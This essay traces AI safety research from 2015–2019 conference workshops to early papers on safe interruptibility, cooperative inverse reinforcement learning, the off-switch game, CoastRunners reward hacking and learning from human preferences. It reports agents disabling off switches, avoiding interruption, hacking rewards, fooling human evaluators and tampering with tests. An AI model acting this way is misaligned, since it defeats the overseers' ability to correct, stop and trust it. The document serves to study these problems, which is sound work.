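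LeCun and Ng sat on the second panel, "Human-level AI – if, how, and when?" LeCun compared the route to general AI to a journey through foggy mountains, where travellers can see some peaks but do not know how many others are hidden. He also repeated his argument that machines would not have the drives that make people harm each other. According to Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, Ng changed the location in his overpopulation analogy from Mars to Alpha Centauri. His main argument was that even the best forecasters cannot predict anything five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan, who chaired the panel, pointed out that someone who knows nothing about the world after five years cannot rule out general AI in twenty. This is a good reply to Ng's confidence that the danger was remote, but it does not address his other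 objection, that nobody could do useful work on it yet.

Shane Legg of DeepMind answered that objection on the evening panel, after talks by Nick Bostrom and Percy Liang. Six months before *Concrete Problems* appeared, he listed research that could start at once: keeping an agent's goals stable, making agents interruptible, containing them in a "sandbox", and turning thought experiments like those in *Superintelligence* into formal problems. Legg thought AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized", because the press exaggerated how soon the risks would arrive while researchers gave the technical problems too little attention.

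The panellists also disagreed about interpretability, or how well people can understand why a system behaves as it does. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, and that better learning methods would provide this anyway. Liang wanted it so that researchers could explain their systems to everyone else. Dwork thought they needed a clearer definition before drawing any conclusions. Oren Etzioni made the same complaint about AI safety as a whole.

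Ng made the most notable concession. Krakovna reported that he had endorsed long-term safety research, saying that it was not his cup of tea but that someone should be working on it. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) quoted him as saying, "I'm actually glad there are other parts of society studying ethical parts of AI." The quotation is weaker than Krakovna's summary, because research on ethics need not involve technical safety work, and "other parts of society" suggests people outside his field. He may have made both remarks, and in both he approved of other people doing such work.

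Conn concluded that the participants agreed on the need to work on safety but disagreed about when to start. She worked for a co-sponsor, and her conclusion obscures real disagreement, since a person who expects human-level AI in several centuries can agree to start "later" without ever having to do anything. Lawrence, a more independent witness whose own concerns were privacy and the use of personal data, remembered that the audience received the symposium warmly.

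### "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", 2016 and 2017

The workshops that followed had a more technical purpose. In April 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, soon to be a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, invited papers for "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", to be held at ICML in New York on 23 June. He organised it with Dietterich, Liang, Weller, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system which had performed well in the past would do so on new or hostile inputs, giving self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. The only hint of a longer view was the hope that AI systems would be "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes the open letter of 2015.

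A second edition took place at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto replaced Dietterich and the two MIRI researchers as organisers. The sponsors were Open Philanthropy, CSER and another Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In the second call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) added "value learning", which covers how a system can learn what people want and how it should act while it is unsure. The official workshop book (NIPS, 2016) doesn't mention this topic, so a conference-goer who read only the book would have expected the workshop to be about reliability engineering. The organisers may have thought of the topic after submitting their description.

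That is mostly what the audience heard. A selection from the programme shows how the organisers mixed the two kinds of work.

| Speaker or authors | Subject | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Sculley | Testing machine-learning products before release | Talk |
| Kochenderfer | Avoiding collisions between aircraft | Talk |
| Goodfellow | Inputs designed to fool a neural network | Talk |
| Dragan | Learning reliable objectives | Talk |
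| Lipton and colleagues | Agents that repeat disastrous mistakes | Paper |
| Armstrong and Leike | Agents that influence what they learn about their own reward | Paper |
| Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell | Drawbacks of making robots obey an off switch | Poster |

Of the twelve talks, only Anca Dragan's had a title about objectives. Another talk, "Summoning Demons", was about software bugs, though its title came from Musk's image.

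The paper by Zachary Lipton and his colleagues could interest both groups. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stores its last 10,000 moves and learns from random samples of them. At first, 200 of the stored moves are falls down the stairs. As the robot learns to avoid the stairs, moves without falls gradually replace the old ones. Once the last fall is gone, nothing in the training data marks the stairs as dangerous, and the robot may eventually drive over the edge again. Lipton's team added a second model, called "intrinsic fear", that estimates how likely each situation is to lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent loses points for getting into dangerous situations. A robotics engineer could use this to save money on broken robots, while someone worried about advanced AI could see it as progress on safe exploration, so the two could discuss the paper without agreeing on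 why it mattered.

The paper by Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike was closer to the older safety literature. They studied an agent that learns its reward from a person while trying to maximize that reward. If a robot must clean whichever room its owner prefers, it has a reason to nudge the owner towards preferring the smallest one.

CSER reported that the workshop featured 29 papers "in AI safety", which is true only if the term includes much ordinary reliability research. Viktoriya Krakovna's *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016) listed only three papers from the workshop as relevant to long-term safety, though she did not claim that her list was complete. She was pleased by the amount of safety work across the conference, which nearly 6,000 people attended, but wanted more variety, because most of the papers she chose were about inferring a person's goals from behaviour.

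The organisers kept the neutral title, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, for ICML in Sydney the following August, and again described the subject as robustness, awareness of change and adaptation to it. The ICML (2017) programme lists Smitha Milli among the four organisers. She had presented the off-switch poster in Barcelona eight months earlier.

### "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", 2017

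At NIPS in December 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud and Dragan, joined by David Krueger, ran a workshop with a bolder title, which used the word "aligned". Every engineer wants a system to be reliable, but calling it "aligned" assumes that it pursues objectives and that these could differ from what people want, a possibility that sceptics such as LeCun had played down. The word also came from safety writers, and MIRI had used it in the titles of both its research agendas.

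In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues still introduced the subject carefully, without mentioning superintelligence or extinction. They compared misaligned machines to people with misaligned incentives, pointed out that reinforcement-learning agents already hacked their rewards, and made reliability one of the workshop's three main challenges. Anqi Liu spoke about classifiers that face unfamiliar data, as in Barcelona, so some research fitted equally well under either workshop's title.

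The rest of the programme had changed more. Satinder Singh, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, spoke about side effects, and Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Leike spoke about learning from human judgement. The workshop ended with a discussion of open problems in AI alignment, whereas the 2016 workshop had ended with a panel on making machine learning reliable in practice.

Ian Goodfellow, who had spoken in Barcelona about adversarial examples, now connected them to alignment. An adversarial example is an input that makes a neural network give a badly wrong answer, often after a change too small for a person to notice. Suppose a robot has learned to estimate its owner's satisfaction with each way of cleaning, $x$. The estimate is

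$$\hat{R}(x) = R(x) + e(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is the owner's real satisfaction and $e(x)$ is the network's error. Let there be 1,000 ways of cleaning, with real values between 0 and 10. The network is accurate to within one point for 999 of them, but it gives a score of 50 to one odd pattern of dirt smeared across the rug, whose real value is 0. A robot that chose at random would smear the dirt once in a thousand attempts. A robot that maximises $\hat{R}$ will do it every time. Nobody has to attack the robot, because its own search for a high score finds the error. Goodfellow added that it is not enough to make the agent cautious when it is uncertain, since an adversarial example can leave a network highly confident in the wrong answer.

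Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compared a reward function to an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation, and the party that has to follow either one can exploit it. A cleaner whose contract says only "vacuum the floors" will still pick up an earring instead of vacuuming it up, because people fill the gaps in a contract with common sense. Krakovna thought the problem was harder with artificial agents, which lacked this common sense.

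In *Deep Safety* (2017), an account of the conference published by the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna described her general sense that near-term safety was "now mainstream" and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". She had reason to hope this was true, because she had co-founded the institute, helped organise the 2015 symposium and then joined DeepMind's safety team. Her evidence included several prominent presentations and a keynote in which Pieter Abbeel asked how people could align machines that might one day be smarter than they were. She did not count papers or survey other attendees.

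### Safety in the title, 2019 and later

By 2019 organisers were using the word "safety" openly. AAAI hosted the SafeAI workshop in Honolulu on 27 January, ICLR hosted Safe Machine Learning in New Orleans on 6 May, and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) held a similar event in Macao that August. In their call on EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019* page, the Honolulu organisers wrote that researchers must "bridge short-term with long-term issues". Their programme, listed on CSER's *SafeAI 2019* page, included keynotes by Francesca Rossi and by Sandeep Neema of DARPA, which was funding work on dependable autonomous systems.

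Krakovna co-organised the New Orleans workshop, partly to bring the near-term and long-term communities together. She counted the 35 accepted papers by subject in her *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019).

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other work on robustness | 3 |
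| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Although the workshop's organisers wanted papers on long-term safety, only one paper in seven was about it. Half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, so the selection partly reflected what machine-learning researchers were already studying. These figures are better evidence than Krakovna's impression of 2017, and they suggest that the change she described was happening slowly, as she said.

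The five papers do show that ideas from the older safety organisations could reach ordinary experiments through workshops. Ryan Carey tested quantilization, a method that Taylor had developed at MIRI for agents that should not pursue a score too hard. A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the top 10% of actions by estimated score, instead of always choosing the highest. In the rug example, it would pick from the 100 highest-scoring ways of cleaning and smear the dirt, on average, once in a hundred attempts instead of every time. Carey altered three standard test environments so that the score the agent received differed from the true one. In all three, the quantilizing agent earned a higher true score than an ordinary reinforcement learner or an agent that imitated demonstrations.

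Krueger and his colleagues studied agents that make their task easier by changing the situation they face. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early to make the answer more predictable. They produced this behaviour in an experiment and showed a way to avoid it. During the panels, someone cautioned that near-term and long-term problems may look alike without sharing solutions, so a workshop that combined them could give a false impression of progress.

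By 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* called safety workshops and panels a "regular fixture" of NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Fairness researchers also began with a workshop at ICML, but theirs grew into a separate conference with its own reviewers. Safety researchers continued to meet at the general conferences, where they had less control over what counted as good work but were more likely to meet people who did not share their concerns.

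The word "safety" sometimes referred to other concerns. In *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, Chen, Xie and colleagues introduced an ICLR 2021 workshop with the example that self-driving cars should not hit pedestrians. By 2025 there was enough research for workshops on narrower topics, and organisers no longer needed to present alignment as a branch of reliability engineering. That year ICLR hosted a workshop on "bidirectional human-AI alignment", which also considers how people adapt to AI, and ICML hosted one on technical AI governance.

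### Sceptics and sympathisers

The 2015 symposium had the best chance of reaching sceptics, because it competed with only two other symposia and LeCun and Ng shared the stage with Bostrom. There is no sign that it changed their minds. LeCun mocked the idea of a robot takeover two months later, and by March Ng was again comparing fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun was at least willing to keep talking, since he had proposed a further meeting on the future of AI in New York that January.

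The workshops competed for their audience. The NIPS workshop book lists 27 others on the same day as "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", so anyone who thought safety research was a waste of time could go elsewhere. LeCun, Ng and Etzioni do not appear on the NIPS workshop programmes of 2016 or 2017. Many of the organisers were already committed to the subject. Dietterich and Liang held grants from the Future of Life Institute, Critch and Taylor worked for MIRI, and Steinhardt had helped to write *Concrete Problems*. Even in 2019 the New Orleans workshop drew only about 100 people, and three of its five long-term papers had authors who had organised or spoken at "Aligned Artificial Intelligence".

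Many of the other participants, neither sceptics nor converts, worked on security, testing or unfamiliar data, and came because a call for papers about reliability suited their work. Goodfellow is the clearest example. His 2016 talk was called "Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training", the next year's was "Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI", and the one he gave in Honolulu was "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety". He may have connected his research to AI safety through colleagues rather than the workshops, but the workshops gave him an audience for the idea.

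Workshops also helped researchers who were already convinced that AI safety mattered. Krueger remembered his fellow students in Montreal looking at him as if he were crazy. Four years after he started there, he was helping to run a NIPS workshop on alignment. For a young researcher like him, an official place on the programme could matter more than LeCun's approval.

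## The first safety papers accepted at leading conferences

Safety papers also began to pass full conference review in 2016, while the workshops were growing. The best-known early papers dealt with an agent that might learn to avoid its off switch, a robot that does not know what its owner wants, and a program that learns a goal from people's choices between short video clips. Safety writers had argued about these subjects informally for years, and the papers added definitions, proofs and experiments.

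### Stopping a robot without teaching it to avoid the button

The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) is smaller than NIPS or ICML but reviews papers similarly. In May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, it accepted a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagined a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for a trip outside is therefore only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator only meant to keep it dry. A robot that could reach its own off button might learn to disable it for the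 same reason. The reward function is correct, but the problem arises because the robot treats the operator's interventions as part of its task.

Armstrong had earlier proposed paying an agent compensation for the reward it loses to an interruption. The new idea was to make the interruption part of the agent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and when the operator presses the button, the robot temporarily follows a special interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ instead of its own policy $\pi$. In state $s$ it takes action $a$ with probability

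$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ ranges from 0, when the situation does not call for an interruption, to 1, when it does, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the robot obeys at step $t$. Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 still lets the robot learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a robot has no reason to avoid or seek the button.

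They then applied the definition to two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and both adjust one entry after every step. Q-learning uses the rule

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\bigl[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\bigr],$$

while Sarsa uses

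$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\bigl[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight future rewards get. The rules differ only in the last term, where Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next and Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the warehouse robot has learned that, once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, so it values going outside at 1. Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$. The robot goes outside, which earns no reward in itself, and the operator stops it because of the rain.

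| Algorithm | New value of going outside |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 1) = 1 |
| Sarsa | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 0) = 0.9 |

After many trips, half of them in the rain, Sarsa's estimate settles near 0.5. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the robot stays inside. Q-learning's estimate remains at 1, because carrying a box is still the best available action even when the operator prevents it. Orseau and Armstrong repaired Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, the repaired version updates its table with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

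They proved that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each of which the robot can reach from any other, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The robot must also keep trying every action in every state, so it cannot obey every press from the start. If it always stopped at the door, it would never learn the value of carrying boxes. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of ignoring the button after $n$ visits to a state is $c/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, the robot ignores one press in ten after 100 visits. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but slows the learning.

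These assumptions fit badly with real emergencies. One of the paper's examples is a robot at the edge of a cliff. It needs a button that works the first time, and if the robot falls, it can't get back to every other state.

Orseau and Armstrong also answered a claim they attributed to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a "superintelligent" agent might resist shutdown because it would lose reward. As a counterexample, they proved that an idealised agent, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can meet a slightly weaker version of their definition. No real computer could run this agent, and under their schedule it can still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. The theorem shows that great learning ability need not bring resistance to shutdown, but it doesn't show that the systems companies build will accept shutdown without being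 designed to.

MIRI called the paper a new approach to corrigibility, its term for an agent's willingness to accept correction. Newspapers called it "Google's big red button". The difficulty is in keeping an agent from learning to avoid such a button, which is itself easy to add. Other researchers soon built on the paper's definition of safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended it to several agents that learn together and that operators can interrupt separately.

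*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned safe interruptibility into a test. An agent has to go through a narrow corridor where it is often interrupted, but it can take a longer path to a button that disables the interruptions. Q-learning passes the test in theory. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without a table of values, do not pass without modification. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods were easy to fix. Policy-gradient methods later became the usual way to train language models with reinforcement learning.

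### A robot that does not know its goal

Orseau and Armstrong assumed a correct reward function. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all at Berkeley, studied the case where nobody can write one down. NIPS accepted their paper for its main track in 2016, and the acknowledgements list the Future of Life Institute and DARPA among the funders.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) started from an example in Russell's own textbook, a vacuum robot that dumps out its dirt to collect it again. An existing technique, inverse reinforcement learning, seemed to offer a solution. In this technique, a program watches a person, assumes that they are acting optimally, and works out which reward function would explain their behaviour.

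"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identified two faults in having a robot learn a person's goals by watching them act. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring that person coffee. Second, and less obviously, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long. A person who wanted to teach would slow down and explain, and the robot would ask questions.

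Their remedy, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game with two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$. Its full definition is

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. $\Theta$ is the set of possible preferences. The game starts with a state and a preference $\theta$ drawn at random from the distribution $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At every step both players act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The robot therefore always aims to earn reward for the human, but it has to find out what that reward is.

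The paper's worked example is about paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human moves first and can make two items in any combination. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$ and the human makes what she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her total rises from 46.92 to 51.

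Making one of each gives her a total of 51, while making only staples gives $92(1-\theta)$ and making only paperclips gives $92\theta$. Making one of each is therefore her best choice when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, so a robot built on that assumption would misread a person who was trying to teach it.

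Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. One program, playing the human, moved through a grid in which some areas were worth more than others, and a second program, playing the robot, inferred the values from the route. They repeated this with 500 randomly chosen sets of values. A route that visited several good areas taught the robot more than a route that went straight to the best one and stayed there. The experiment shows that such teaching would work, but because no people took part, it doesn't show that robot owners would teach this way.

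They also proved that a single planner that does not know $\theta$ could solve the game, which makes it far easier than most problems in which two players have private information. With 100 states of the world and ten possible preferences, the planner has 1,000 combinations to consider. It must still choose a rule for what the human would do under each preference, and with five actions and ten preferences there are $5^{10}$ such rules, nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by exploiting the human's knowledge of everything relevant. Its method also works when the human is not perfectly rational.

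NIPS accepted the paper even though one reviewer, who called it well written, found its technical quality and novelty "doubtful". In the review, which is still online, the reviewer also doubted that people in practice give the expert demonstrations that the algorithms assume. The paper makes much the same point when it warns that experienced users will depart from such demonstrations.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, objected that CIRL abstracts away important details. The human might solve the game efficiently by sending $\theta$ to the robot in code at the start, after which both would pursue a known reward. But nobody can write human preferences down as a short code, which is why the problem exists. The agenda still credited CIRL with two insights that motivated its own approach. The game is probably best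 understood as a precise statement of the problem, and much less as a method engineers could use on a real household robot.

### When a robot should accept an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers then applied the idea to the public debate over whether machines would try to preserve themselves. The paper cited the interview in which Yann LeCun had said that machines would have no survival instinct unless engineers built one in. It contrasted his view with Omohundro's argument and Russell's summary that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The researchers thought the debate had relied too much on informal arguments, so they proposed a game small enough to solve exactly. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted the paper for its 2017 programme.

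The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the human, $U_a$. It can act at once and bypass the human, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which and decides rationally.

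| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than the next best choice. The human's decision tells the robot whether the action is good, and information of this kind can't lower the expected value of a decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote this advantage as

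$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a\bigr] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a], 0\},$$

where $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. They proved that $\Delta$ is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. The robot keeps its off switch working because a press would be evidence that it was about to do harm.

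The argument weakens when the human makes mistakes. Let the human make the right decision with probability $q$, whether the action is good or bad. The value of deferring is then

$$0.6 \times q \times 10 - 0.4 \times (1-q) \times 10 = 10q - 4.$$

| Chance that the human is right | Value of deferring | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | Defer |
| 90% | 5 | Defer |
| 70% | 3 | Defer |
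| 60% | 2 | Defer or act |
| 50% | 1 | Act at once |

The turning point is 60%, the same as the robot's confidence that the action is good. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot does best to defer only if the human is at least as likely to be right as the robot's own best guess. If the robot becomes 95% confident, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring to a human who is right 90% of the time is worth only 8.5, so the robot does better to disable its switch.

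Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and reached the same general conclusion that a robot certain of its goal will defer only to a perfectly rational human. Their example was a self-driving car, which should not offer a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. Refusing to defer is sensible for the car, but it would be alarming in a powerful system that was confident and wrong.

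The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called this a fine balance, since a robot that is too certain may override the human and one that is too uncertain keeps asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that the game involves only one decision and that the human's press is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, investigate for itself, and then decide. They left the case in which the robot's model of the human is wrong for later work.

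Researchers were still working on the off-switch game nearly a decade later. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference and the robot estimates the human's utilities with a machine-learning model. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone does not guarantee this. The analysis assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs, which the researchers admit is unlikely in practice.

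The game supports Russell's side of the argument about survival instincts, but it also describes a machine with a reason to leave its off switch alone, a design that LeCun's careful engineers could aim for. Neither result shows whether trained neural networks weigh expected values in this way.

### The boat that never finished the race

These papers contained proofs and small simulations, so a sceptic could still ask whether bad objectives caused trouble in practice. In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei offered an answer in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which described an agent they had trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course.

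The agent found a lagoon where it could keep turning in a large circle, knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

This is better evidence than a thought experiment because nobody had designed the game to cause the failure. The researchers had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score measured racing. They were also among the people best placed to foresee the problem, since Amodei had led *Concrete Problems* six months earlier. However, the damage happened only in a game, and anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see what had gone wrong. LeCun had argued that engineers would catch such errors in testing, and in this case they did. Clark and Amodei reported one striking case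 in a blog post that wasn't peer reviewed, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

The CoastRunners example lasted because it was easy to understand and researchers could explain it. DeepMind (2020) classed the game's targets as a shaping reward, meaning points that guide a learner towards a distant goal. A designer can make such rewards safe by taking away as many points for going back as the learner gets for progress, so that a full circle earns nothing, but the CoastRunners targets did not work this way.

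*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 NeurIPS paper, opens with the boat example and examines when a substitute reward is "unhackable", meaning that raising it can never lower the true reward. If the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, this is possible only when one of the two rewards is constant and so gives no guidance. Unhackable substitutes that give guidance exist when the agent's choice of policies is limited. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) also uses the boat as a teaching case for philosophy students, with discussion questions.

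Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent could imitate human players, or learn a common-sense idea of racing from similar games. They also thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

Six months later, Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a test of human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot. It would be far too expensive for a person to score every move, because the agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network to predict people's judgements. Three processes run at the same time:

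1. The agent practises and tries to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip or calls it a tie.
3. The reward network adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices collected so far.

If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for each moment of a clip, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

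$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r_1}{\exp \sum \hat r_1 + \exp \sum \hat r_2}.$$

Suppose a vacuum robot steers around a chair in clip 1 and bumps into it in clip 2, and the predicted rewards total 3 for clip 1 and 2 for clip 2. The predicted probability that the owner prefers clip 1 is then $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 73%. Training adjusts the network only slightly if the owner chooses clip 1. If the owner chooses clip 2, the adjustment is larger and raises the predicted reward for clip 2 relative to clip 1. The difference between two players' chess ratings similarly predicts who will win. Because people sometimes click the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

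"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the agent, and then on three behaviours for which no score existed.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training with the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed |
| Backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
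| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Succeeded for much of the time |

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the feedback on the robot tasks and games. They spent three to five seconds comparing each pair of video clips, which added up to between half an hour and five hours per task. The researchers estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

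The Atari results were uneven. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, while an agent exploring at random seldom passed one. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips people compared were confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single training run, and the researchers themselves judged the backflips and the other new behaviours. Still, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that under an hour of human choices produced a more elegant backflip than a reward function the researchers had spent two hours writing by hand.

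Two failures mattered for safety. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. It was exploiting a flaw in the learned reward, much as the boat had exploited one in a programmed score. Collecting new comparisons regularly during training reduced this problem. In the other case, a robot hand meant to grasp an object positioned itself between the object and the camera, and the people watching approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added thick lines to the image to help people judge depth, but this would not help someone judge a task they did not understand.

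### From backflips to language models

The first extensions also used games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) first trained the agent on recordings of expert players and then improved it with comparisons, since an agent that only imitates people can hardly become much better than they are. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, treated preference learning as an established way for people to train agents.

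The larger change came when researchers replaced the video clips with text. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of writing to predict the next word, which makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful. In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Christiano and Amodei used people's choices between passages to adjust GPT-2, an early language model. The next year another OpenAI team trained models to write summaries that people preferred to those written by humans. Both teams used essentially the same preference formula as before, but compared two answers to a prompt instead of two clips.

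Usually the trainers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the new one, training tries to raise the average value of

$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

for answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The penalty makes it costly for the model to produce strange text that happens to score well, which is the same kind of failure as the endless Pong rallies. If $\beta$ is too small, the model exploits errors in the learned reward, and if it is too large, the model barely changes.

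In early 2022 OpenAI used the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar procedure for ChatGPT, released that November, and competitors adopted it too. Companies were now building commercial products with a technique that a safety team had developed on simulated robots.

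Preference learning is still a standard part of training chatbots in 2026, alongside newer methods. Some developers skip the separate reward network and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Others have a second AI model make many of the choices, following written principles. For mathematics and programming, companies increasingly use rewards that a computer can check, such as whether an answer is correct. These rewards don't depend on unreliable human judgment, but a model can again score well without doing the task, as the boat did, for example by tampering with the tests.

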